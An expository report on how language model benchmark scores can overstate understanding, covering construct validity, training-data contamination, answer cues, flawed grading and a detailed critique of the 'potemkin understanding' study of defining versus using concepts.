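# Detecting illusory understanding in language model benchmark answers

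## What a benchmark score is taken to show, and how it can overstate understanding

A language model is a large neural network trained to produce text by predicting the next word. Developers and researchers compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for grading the answers. Many people take a high score as a sign that a model understands the subject of the questions. However, a model sometimes answers a question correctly and then fails a further question that anyone who understood the first answer would get right. Its understanding is then illusory, because it lacks the ability that people would normally infer from its correct answer.

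Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyming scheme is, and it correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then asked it to complete a four-line ABAB poem by filling in the last word of the third line, which had to rhyme with "out" at the end of the first. GPT-4o supplied "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

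Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no human would give this combination of answers. That is a little strong, since a hurried person might write a bad line and admit it a moment later. But it would be very odd for a person to do this regularly, because someone who can state the rule and hear that two words do not rhyme has everything the task requires.

### From a score to a claim about understanding

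Benchmarks strongly influence AI research. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep learning boom, and developers now create and solve new benchmarks for language models at a steady pace. One of the best known is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), whose name suggests that it measures understanding. Ananya's *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes it as some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to law.

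The usual score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. To read it one also needs the chance level, which is the accuracy that blind guessing would produce: 25% with four options, 50% with two. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

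If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers on four-option questions, but only 40% on two-option questions. These figures are rough estimates, because guesses are rarely random when partial knowledge helps to eliminate options.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions from which those were sampled. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another sample might have been easier or harder. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

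Statistics can justify predicting a model's score on similar questions, but not concluding that it understands the subject, because understanding should also show in tasks very different from the test. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that scores 95% on one random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on the next, but that doesn't guarantee it can write a poem or advise a client. They note that researchers used to be more careful about this inference, and nobody credited a program that classified X-rays well with understanding vision. Language models get more credit partly because they take the same exams as people. A good exam result usually does indicate understanding in people, for reasons that depend on the kinds of mistakes people tend to make.

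Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Ananya, objects that beating humans on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They cannot observe a personality trait directly, so they use a questionnaire to measure it and have to show that the questionnaire does so well. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure.

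*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of how much attention the makers of AI benchmarks pay to whether their tests measure what they are meant to measure. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the reviewers recorded what ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, what task was used to measure it, how the authors scored the answers and what they concluded.

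Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of the intended ability.

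The exact percentages are uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. The counts describe how people build and report benchmarks, which is only indirect evidence of how good the benchmarks are, since a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

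Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability, including what falls outside it.
- Measure that ability and nothing else, for instance by checking whether a strict answer format is what trips models up.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task. An exam that forbids calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model handles large ones.
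- State the weaknesses of any older dataset that the benchmark reuses.
- Check whether the questions have leaked into training data, and hold some back.
- Report uncertainty when comparing models.
- Analyse the errors.
- Argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They are doubtful when people also take the result as evidence of logical reasoning.

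A more quantitative approach compares benchmarks that are meant to test the same ability. If they do, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should be less similar to those from benchmarks of other abilities. Kearns proposes a statistical model for this, in which a language model's size influences its abilities and those abilities produce its scores, with some measurement error. On this account, leaving size out is a mistake because the estimated "ability" then mostly reflects the language model's size.

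Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how benchmarks rank models, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. Benchmarks of safety-related properties such as bias often agreed only weakly with each other, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposed orders. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, so the data give little reason to think that the two groups measure different things. A shared scoring format also predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared ability did.

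The benchmark BBQ is supposed to detect social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that one cannot tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Accordingly, the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembles their ranking on reasoning benchmarks more than their ranking on other bias benchmarks.

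Agreement between benchmarks is useful evidence, but it can miss the kind of failure in the rhyme example. If ten benchmarks all asked for definitions, their results would agree, and a model that could define every concept but use none of them would come top of all ten. Detecting this failure requires asking the model to use the concepts. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) makes the related argument that adding up scores is not enough without a theory of how abilities should relate to one another, against which researchers can compare the results.

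### Four ways a score can mislead

A correct answer can fail to show understanding for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

A benchmark score can overstate understanding if the model saw the test during training. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the public web, so questions and answers end up in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a case involving SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public projects. OpenAI probed models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Memorization also helped OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solve a task whose hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which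 the problem description did not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced the parameter.

Contamination is hard to measure from outside, since companies rarely disclose their training data. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used web search as a proxy and found exact or nearly exact copies of 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Their automated check missed many cases that human searchers found, so the true share may well be higher. Finding a question online doesn't show that a particular model memorised it. The usual test for that is to ask the question again in altered form.

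A surface cue may give the answer away. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that never sees the question can pick the soda can because it is the only drink. To test how well such cues predict the answer, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose the right option from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10% because there are ten options. On a revised, two-option version of TruthfulQA, it reached 83%.

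These figures show that the cues exist, but a model that sees the question may not rely on them. Even success without the question is not always a trick. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models sometimes infer the missing question from the options and then answer it. In the soda example, a model might notice that the other items are hard to recycle and guess that the question was about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

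The answer key or the grader may be wrong. If the key lists a wrong option as correct, a model that makes the same mistake gains a point. It is also common for correct answers to be marked wrong. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so working programs failed. OpenAI chose the 138 because a model struggled with them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is surely lower. Still, about 82 of the problems reviewed were flawed, which is a sixth of the full set.

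Finally, a model may correctly answer a question that is new to it and soundly graded, yet still be unable to use the concept, as in the rhyme example. Mancoridis and colleagues found this pattern across seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates should not be taken to describe current models. The rest of this report is about the gap between defining a concept and using it.

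### What "understanding" has to mean here

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can understand anything, but testing for this gap requires only a working definition. Here, understanding a concept means using it reliably and consistently across the tasks it applies to. A concept is a rule that sorts cases into instances and non-instances. "Haiku" is a concept because it divides poems into those that are haikus and those that are not, whereas the year of Lincoln's birth is a fact that sorts nothing. On this definition, someone who understands the ABAB rhyme scheme can state it, recognise it in a poem, complete an unfinished verse, and recognise that the completed verse follows the scheme. A single mistake is compatible with understanding, but frequent failure is not. The definition does not specify what happens inside the model.

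Before concluding that a model has failed to use a concept, evaluators have to rule out other explanations. Contamination and surface cues mostly weaken the evidence from the correct first answer. If the model recited that answer or guessed it from the options, there was little reason to think it understood the concept, and a later failure is unsurprising. An incorrect answer key or careless grading does the most harm on the follow-up question, where it can make a good answer look like a failure of understanding.

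The rhyme example is convincing on the second point, because anyone can hear that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme. It is weaker on the first. GPT-4o wrote its definition without answer options, so it could not have used cues in them, but explanations of ABAB are common on the web and the model may have been repeating one. Students also learn the definition from a book, but a student who can state it correctly can nearly always finish the verse.

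## Choosing the question whose right answer would show understanding in a person

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly usually moves on. The student could still misjudge any of thousands of poems, but the teacher rarely needs to check. Mancoridis and colleagues try to explain why this test works for people and when it would work for a language model.

Their explanation starts from how people misunderstand concepts. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the pattern is 5, 7 and 5, will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. Of the many conceivable ways to misunderstand a concept, people make only a few, and a good exam has a question to catch each one.

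### The framework

Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. For "haiku", *X* contains poems and possible definitions of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each string in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation is correct, and Mancoridis and colleagues write it *f*\*. They call the set of interpretations that people can have *F_h*, and the set that language models can have *F_l*. Every member of *F_h* other than *f*\* is a human misunderstanding.

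A keystone is a minimal set *S* of strings such that the only interpretation in *F_h* that agrees with *f*\* on every string in *S* is *f*\* itself. If any string were dropped from *S*, some human misunderstanding would agree with *f*\* on all the remaining strings. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on every string in a keystone but differs from *f*\* on some other string. Each string on which the two differ is a potemkin.

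Suppose for simplicity that a haiku needs only three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. The table gives five questions, the correct answers, three ways a person might misunderstand the concept, and one pattern of answers that a person would be unlikely to give. The first question is whether a definition is correct, and the others are whether a poem is a haiku. A cross marks a wrong answer.

| Interpretation | Definition: "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 5-8-5 poem about snow | 5-7-5 poem about traffic | 6-6-5 poem about a pond | 5-7-5 poem about snow |
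|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Person: the pattern is 5-8-5 | no ✗ | yes ✗ | no ✗ | no | no ✗ |
| Person: any three lines with 17 syllables in all | no ✗ | no | yes | yes ✗ | yes |
| Person: 5-7-5, and it must be about nature | no ✗ | no | no ✗ | no | yes |
| Non-human pattern | yes | yes ✗ | yes | no | no ✗ |

All three people reject the correct definition. If people misread the concept only in these ways, the definition question would be a keystone on its own. The traffic poem and the pond poem together make another keystone, since two of the people misjudge the first and the third misjudges the second. A respondent with the non-human pattern answers both keystones correctly, but then accepts a poem with an extra syllable and rejects a regular one about snow.

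The main result is that keystones are a valid test of understanding in models if *F_l* = *F_h*. If a model's interpretation belongs to *F_h* and agrees with *f*\* on a keystone, it must be *f*\*, by the definition of a keystone. This proof requires only that every model interpretation is also a human one, so the result still holds if models avoid some human mistakes.

If a model passes a keystone and then misjudges a string, its interpretation lies outside *F_h*, and a test that relies on human mistakes is not valid for it. Since *F_l* covers all possible language models, the general guarantee fails if there is even one such case. That case doesn't show that any other model has the same fault, so each new model needs its own test.

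The framework's definitions work best for a model that makes consistent errors. A function *f* gives each string a single value, but GPT-4o supplied "soft" as a rhyme for "out" and then denied that the two words rhyme. If writing the line counts as judging it valid, GPT-4o judged the same string both valid and invalid, which no single *f* can describe.

### Why success on new questions is not enough

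A model's score on one exam predicts its score on another drawn from the same source, but the non-human pattern in the table shows that this is little evidence of understanding.

Suppose 98% of an exam's questions resemble the definition, the traffic poem and the pond poem, and 2% resemble the two snow poems. A model with this pattern would score about 98% on both this exam and next year's. If someone used the model to judge a collection in which half the poems were like the snow poems, it would be right half the time.

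A person's exam score supports a prediction about the collection because almost nobody misreads haikus in this way. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that the same prediction for a model requires assuming there are no potemkins. A larger exam from the same source would estimate the 98% more precisely but would not test that assumption.

### Whether models make human mistakes

The condition *F_l* = *F_h* is too strong to hold exactly, but models' mistakes might still resemble people's closely enough for exams to test models' understanding. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' mistakes with students' on 3,202 four-option multiple-choice questions, each answered by at least 50 students. The models were from the Llama and Qwen families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers).

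The models' mistakes overlapped only partly with the students'. When a model chose a wrong option, it chose the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options. The probabilities that models assigned to the wrong options correlated only moderately with how often students picked them, at 0.28 to 0.37 when the models answered by letter.

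The multiple-choice format probably makes the overlap between model and human errors look larger than it is. Test writers base the wrong options on mistakes that students make, so a model that misreads a question in a very strange way still has to pick an option written for a human mistake. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of mathematics problems in which the models' error patterns did not align with the students'.

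Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, approach the same problem with a statistical condition called measurement invariance. Let *X* now stand for the answer to a test question, *ξ* for the ability that the test is meant to measure, and *g* for a group. The test is invariant for that group if

*P*(*X* ≤ *x* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *P*(*X* ≤ *x* | *ξ* = *y*)

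for all values of *x* and *y*. In words, a member of the group has the same chance of each answer as anyone else with the same ability. If models can define concepts that they can't use, a definition question violates the condition, because a model will answer it correctly more often than a person who understands equally little.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait without first checking that it is one, and that researchers should build tests specifically for AI. Their main example is the personality questionnaire, which has no correct answers. Concepts such as "haiku" are easier to test because answers about them can be right or wrong. An evaluator can start with the human question, then check directly whether the model can do what a person who passed it could do.

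### Whether people understand what they can define

All of this assumes that people who answer the keystone questions correctly understand the concept, but students memorise definitions for exams and often can't use them. Mancoridis and colleagues give no method for proving that a set of questions is a keystone. They chose definitions for their own tests, reasoning that we trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands it.

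We could add a fourth person to the haiku table who has memorised the definition but takes any short three-line poem for a haiku. This person would answer the definition question correctly and then wrongly accept the 5-8-5 and 6-6-5 poems. The definition question would no longer be a keystone, and a model that gave the same answers would be making a mistake that a person could also make. The traffic and pond poems would still form a keystone, since the fourth person would get the pond poem wrong.

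Research on physics teaching supports the claim that human mistakes are regular. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test of the Newtonian concept of force. The wrong options come from a list of 28 common misconceptions, including the beliefs that heavier objects fall faster and that the more massive of two colliding objects exerts the greater force. When Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their choices, he was amazed at how predictable their explanations were.

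The same work gives much less support to the idea that a right answer rules out the misconceptions. In the interviews, students who had the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong option, but students fairly often chose the right option for a wrong reason. One question was meant to test whether students add forces correctly, but a student who believes that the stronger force simply wins would reach the same answer. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat a score below about 80% as an upper limit on what a student understands. They trust a consistent pattern across the whole test, with at most an occasional lapse.

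Hestenes also interviewed 16 first-year graduate students in physics and found that only two really understood why things float. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on a submerged object equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. They didn't know that this force comes from the pressure difference between the object's top and bottom. That is close to a human potemkin, although explaining a principle differs from applying it.

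In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) describes a similar discovery in his physics course at Harvard. He had read that after a couple of months of teaching, all students can recite Newton's third law, that two interacting objects exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Many of them still believe that a heavy truck exerts a larger force on a light car than the car does on the truck. He was sure his own students were better than this. When he gave them the test, one student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or "by the way I think about these things".

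Mazur then put two questions about electric circuits on the same midterm exam, a simple conceptual question and a standard calculation that most physicists would consider harder. For 52% of the students, the two scores were within three points of each other, but 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual question and only 9% did worse on the calculation. Some got full marks for the calculation and zero for the conceptual question. They had learned a procedure that earned them marks on ordinary exam problems.

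*Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics* (Tall and Vinner, 1981) separates the words that specify a concept from the "concept image", which is everything a person associates with it, including pictures, examples and habits. A student can learn to give the correct definition on request but still have a wrong concept image, which the student mostly relies on when reasoning about the concept.

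Tall and Vinner asked 22 final-year university students whether the following is a theorem: if *f*(*x*) tends to *b* as *x* tends to *a*, and *g*(*y*) tends to *c* as *y* tends to *b*, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) tends to *c* as *x* tends to *a*. Twenty-one said it was true and refused to change their minds when pressed. It is false. If *f* is always 0, and *g* is 0 everywhere except that *g*(0) = 1, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) is always 1. The students pictured a quantity that gets closer to its limit without reaching it, although the definition they had worked with for two years allows the quantity to reach its limit.

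This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody checked that those 22 students could state the definition. Two years earlier, only 4 students in a group of 70 had given a correct formal definition. On that earlier questionnaire, 17 of the 21 students who offered no definition of a limit correctly explained a particular example, so a definition question would have failed people who could partly use the concept.

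People can also be inconsistent. In another group, 14 of 36 students contradicted themselves by saying that the sum 1 + 9/10 + 9/100 + … has the limit 2 but that 0.999… is less than 1. When asked on a later test to write 0.999… as a fraction, 13 of the 14 said that it equals 1. One student wrote "rubbish" after working out that it had to be 3 × 1/3.

So the premise is false as a general claim about people. But most of these examples come from concepts that conflict with strong everyday intuitions, and the follow-up questions are hard. The premise is much more likely to hold for rhyme schemes and haikus than for forces or limits.

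### What remains if the premise is roughly true

A keystone can be good evidence of understanding without being proof. Suppose that half the students in a class understand a concept, that 95% of those can define it, and that 30% of the rest can define it too. The probability that a student who gives a correct definition understands the concept is then

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%.

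If 90% of those who don't understand could recite the definition anyway, the result would be 51%, and the teacher would have learned almost nothing from the question. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who lack the concept should usually get a good keystone question wrong. The rate of correct answers among those who lack the concept can be low for students and high for models.

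There is some evidence that models often define a concept correctly without understanding it. *CORE* (2025) describes a check in which researchers asked a model to describe the concept behind a mathematics exercise it had just failed. In most cases the model gave a correct and comprehensive definition. One failed exercise doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept, but a question that models usually answer correctly even after such failures can't distinguish very well between models that understand the concept and models that don't.

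A failed follow-up question still matters if the premise is only approximate. A model that accepts 5-8-5 poems as haikus is unreliable on haikus, however many people make the same mistake. But it becomes harder to conclude that people wouldn't fail in the same way. In the strict framework, people who pass the keystone never fail a follow-up question because of a misunderstanding, so any such failure by a model sets it apart from them. If people sometimes fail too, researchers have to measure both failure rates and compare them. For people, Mancoridis and colleagues rely on their own judgment that nobody who understood the concept would produce the failures they give as examples. That judgment is persuasive for rhymes, but I would be much less willing to accept it for a bias such as the "pseudocertainty effect", one of the psychological concepts they tested, without seeing how people do.

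### Picking a keystone in practice

A sensible first step is to list the known ways people misread the concept and check that each leads to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. The list will never be complete, but this check quickly exposes weak questions.

**Asking only for a definition** takes little effort and works for any concept with an agreed definition. It also leaves every kind of application available for the follow-up questions. It suits simple concepts, where a person who knows the rule has nearly everything the task requires. The grading has to be strict, because a model that passes with an incomplete definition may fail later just because it doesn't know the rest. For a Shakespearean sonnet, Mancoridis and colleagues required both the full rhyme scheme and the metre, iambic pentameter.

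**A definition plus applications** is better for concepts that people often learn by rote. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of the quadratic formula, which a student may be able to recite long before they can use it. Suppose the teacher in the invented class above adds one application question, which 95% of the students who understand the concept and 30% of the others answer correctly, whether or not they know the definition. A student who passes the definition question alone has a 76% chance of understanding the concept, and a student who passes both has a 91% chance. However, fewer models pass when applications are added, which leaves fewer cases to study. When Mancoridis and colleagues added applications to their keystones, the models' later performance improved only modestly.

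The type of application matters too. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character knows or believes with questions that require using that information, such as predicting what the character will do. On one benchmark, models did 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points worse on the applied questions. On another, the gap ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points. Passing one kind of application therefore doesn't reliably predict passing another, so the keystone should include the kind a person would have to pass to earn the evaluator's trust.

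**An existing exam question** is useful because many people have already answered it and because it bears directly on what a benchmark score means. The best ones come from tests like the Force Concept Inventory, whose authors catalogued students' misconceptions and interviewed students about their reasons. Mazur's findings suggest that a standard calculation is a worse choice. Published questions may also be in a model's training data, and their wrong options reflect only human mistakes. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that existing computing inventories were designed for human learners, and offers a 51-item taxonomy of models' misconceptions about software security.

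Whichever option the evaluator chooses, the keystone and the follow-up questions are worth trying on people first. If 20 people pass the keystone and none fails a given follow-up question, the true failure rate among such people is probably below 14% (the upper 95% confidence bound). With 60 people and no failures, the bound falls to 5%.

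## Writing follow-up tasks that make the model use the concept

After the model answers the keystone question correctly, the evaluator needs tasks that a person could do reliably only by using the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues built three kinds by hand. A classification task asks whether an example is an instance of the concept. A constrained generation task asks for a new example that also meets extra conditions, which makes a memorised example less likely to work. An editing task asks for a change that turns a non-instance into an instance, or the reverse.

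### Building the benchmark

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and paradox; 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy; and 9 concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each of seven models to define all 32 concepts, and they graded the 224 definitions themselves. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

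For each literary technique, Mancoridis and colleagues collected five true and five false examples. They wrote some themselves and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. For the generation task, they randomly combined a theme, a formal condition and a word, so a model might have to write a paradox about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity". For the editing task, they deleted an important part of an example for the model to fill in. In one haiku, they deleted all of the first line except its last word, "man", so the gap needed four syllables. GPT-4o had defined a haiku correctly but filled the gap incorrectly. The researchers graded the generated and edited texts themselves.

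For game theory, economics PhD students wrote the true and false examples, and programs graded the other two tasks. A program can grade them because a game is a table of numbers listing what each player receives for every combination of actions. In one generation task, the model has to produce a game with a mixed strategy Nash equilibrium in which Player 1 chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In such an equilibrium, players pick their actions at random, and neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

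The examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged whether each post showed each of two biases, with each judgment decided by a majority of three. For generation, a model had to write an example that showed two biases but not a third. For editing, it had to add one line of dialogue to a post. In one post, a woman described her boyfriend's hour-long rant about an actress, and the model had to make it obvious that she was not showing "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. It wrote, "Maybe he's just having a bad day, and it's not that deep."

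The table gives the number of graded answers for each task.

| Domain | Concepts | Classification | Generation | Editing | Who decided what was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 12 | 840 | 84 | 84 | Mancoridis and colleagues |
| Game theory | 9 | 630 | 63 | 630 | PhD students for classification, programs for the rest |
| Psychological biases | 11 | 560 | 77 | 77 | Psychologists |
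| Total | 32 | 2,030 | 224 | 791 | |

All seven models answered the same 290 classification questions, giving 2,030 answers, so a single wrong label can affect the grading of seven answers. Game theory supplies 80% of the editing answers. Programs made grading easy there, so Mancoridis and colleagues collected ten edits per model and concept in game theory and only one elsewhere.

### Results and rescaling

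After a correct definition, which the models gave 94.2% of the time, their potemkin rates were 0.55 on classification, 0.40 on generation and 0.40 on editing. (The main table in the conference version prints 0.44 for classification, but every model's own rate is higher than that, and the appendix has 0.55.)

These three numbers are not on the same scale. Someone who flips a coin gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make guessing score 1. To undo this, divide by two:

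0.55 / 2 = 0.275.

The models thus misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. Generation and editing have no comparable chance level, so a potemkin rate of 0.40 on those tasks means that 40% of the answers were wrong. Classification therefore had the lowest error rate of the three tasks, even though it had the highest potemkin rate.

Doubling the error rate is reasonable if a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, because the doubled rate then equals the share of questions it didn't know. Under that assumption, a potemkin rate of 0.55 would mean that the models were guessing on 55% of the examples. But a model that never guessed, and instead consistently applied a slightly mistaken rule that got 27.5% of the examples wrong, would also have a potemkin rate of 0.55.

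The doubling has already misled at least one careful reader. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that it inflates the results and offers a table with every rate halved. Halving is right for the classification rates but wrong for the generation and editing rates, which were never doubled. For example, Gemini's failure rate for generating game theory examples was 1.00, based on nine answers, and halving it would imply 4.5 failures, which is impossible.

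Averaging the seven models' published rates within each domain shows how much the results depend on the combination of subject and task:

| Domain | Classification (share wrong in brackets) | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 (27%) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 (21%) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 (35%) | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Models were good at writing examples of psychological biases but poor at spotting them in Reddit posts. In game theory they were fairly good at recognising examples and very poor at constructing them. A single "potemkin rate" would hide this and would depend on how many questions of each kind the evaluator asked. For example, if the three domains counted equally, the overall editing rate would be 0.35 instead of 0.40.

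Differences between models are harder to establish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates on generation (0.23) and editing (0.29), while Qwen2-VL had the highest on classification (0.66) and generation (0.62). Their generation gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The generation gap between Claude and GPT-4o (0.38) could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models trained to reason at length before answering, misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples but tied with Qwen2-VL for the highest editing rate (0.52).

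### How much the definitions add

The potemkin rate counts failures only where the model had defined the concept correctly, which is why the failures look so odd. But the models defined almost every concept correctly, so this condition removes very few answers.

Suppose that models fail 40% of the tasks after a correct definition and a share *w* of the tasks after an incorrect one. Their overall failure rate is then

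0.942 × 0.40 + 0.058 × *w*.

The plain error rate is 37.7% if models never misuse a concept after defining it incorrectly, and 43.5% if they always do. The potemkin rate excludes these cases, but is within about four percentage points of the plain error rate either way. An evaluator who skipped the definitions and measured only how often models misused these concepts would have got nearly the same numbers.

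The definitions are still useful because they rule out the explanation that a model never learned what the term means. But they can't show whether defining a concept well makes a model more likely to use it well. That would require comparing failure rates after correct and incorrect definitions, and roughly 13 incorrect definitions across seven models are too few.

### Small samples and doubtful tasks

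Each model generated only one example per concept, so a model's generation rate in a single domain is based on about 8 to 12 answers. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed all nine game theory generation tasks, and the published standard error for both is 0.00. The usual formula always gives zero when all answers have the same outcome, but nine failures out of nine are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 72% (the lower 95% confidence bound).

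The editing rates for game theory have smaller standard errors, around 0.05, because they rest on up to 90 answers per model. These standard errors are probably too low, because they assume that ten edits involving the same concept are independent. In the extreme case where a model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, the 90 answers are only as informative as nine, and a standard error of 0.05 becomes 0.16. An evaluator with a fixed budget learns more about a model from one question on each of 90 concepts than from ten questions on each of nine.

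Some of the tasks also require skills that a person could lack while understanding the concept perfectly well. The equilibrium with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 is a good example. For Player 1 to randomise in this way, Player 2 must be indifferent between the two possible replies, L and R. If *u* stands for Player 2's payoff and Player 1's actions are A and B, the model has to find numbers such that

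0.3 *u*(A, L) + 0.7 *u*(B, L) = 0.3 *u*(A, R) + 0.7 *u*(B, R).

Payoffs of 7, 0, 0 and 3 work because they make both sides equal 2.1. The model must also choose Player 1's payoffs so that Player 1 is willing to randomise. Many people who know what an equilibrium is would need pen and paper for this, and some would get it wrong. In the literary tasks, a model might have to write a paradox in which every sentence starts with a verb. Mancoridis and colleagues graded whether answers met such conditions, so a model could write a good paradox and still fail.

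At least one published prompt seems to set an impossible condition. The prompt for symmetric games requires all the numbers in the payoff table to be different, counting both players' payoffs together. But the players in a symmetric game are interchangeable, so they must receive the same payoff when they choose the same action. The prompt for iterated dominance can also be impossible to satisfy. It requires a game that shrinks from one size to another as players discard inferior strategies, and the sizes come from whole numbers between 1 and 9. If the second size is larger than the first, no such game exists. With only nine generation tasks per model in game theory, one impossible task adds 11 percentage points to the failure rate of a model that would otherwise have passed it. The simplest safeguard is to solve each task before giving it to a model.

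The labels for the psychological biases depend on human judgment, because nobody can compute whether a Reddit post shows the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much others notice you. When three psychologists split two to one, a model that agrees with the minority counts as wrong. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a model that judged every post correctly would have a potemkin rate of 0.20, because the rate is double the share of answers marked wrong.

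The generated examples of biases may have been checked even less. Mancoridis and colleagues describe the labels for these examples as the majority view of the experts, but they also report that six psychologists each graded the seven models' answers for two concepts. That makes 84 judgments for 77 answers, so most answers would have had a single grader.

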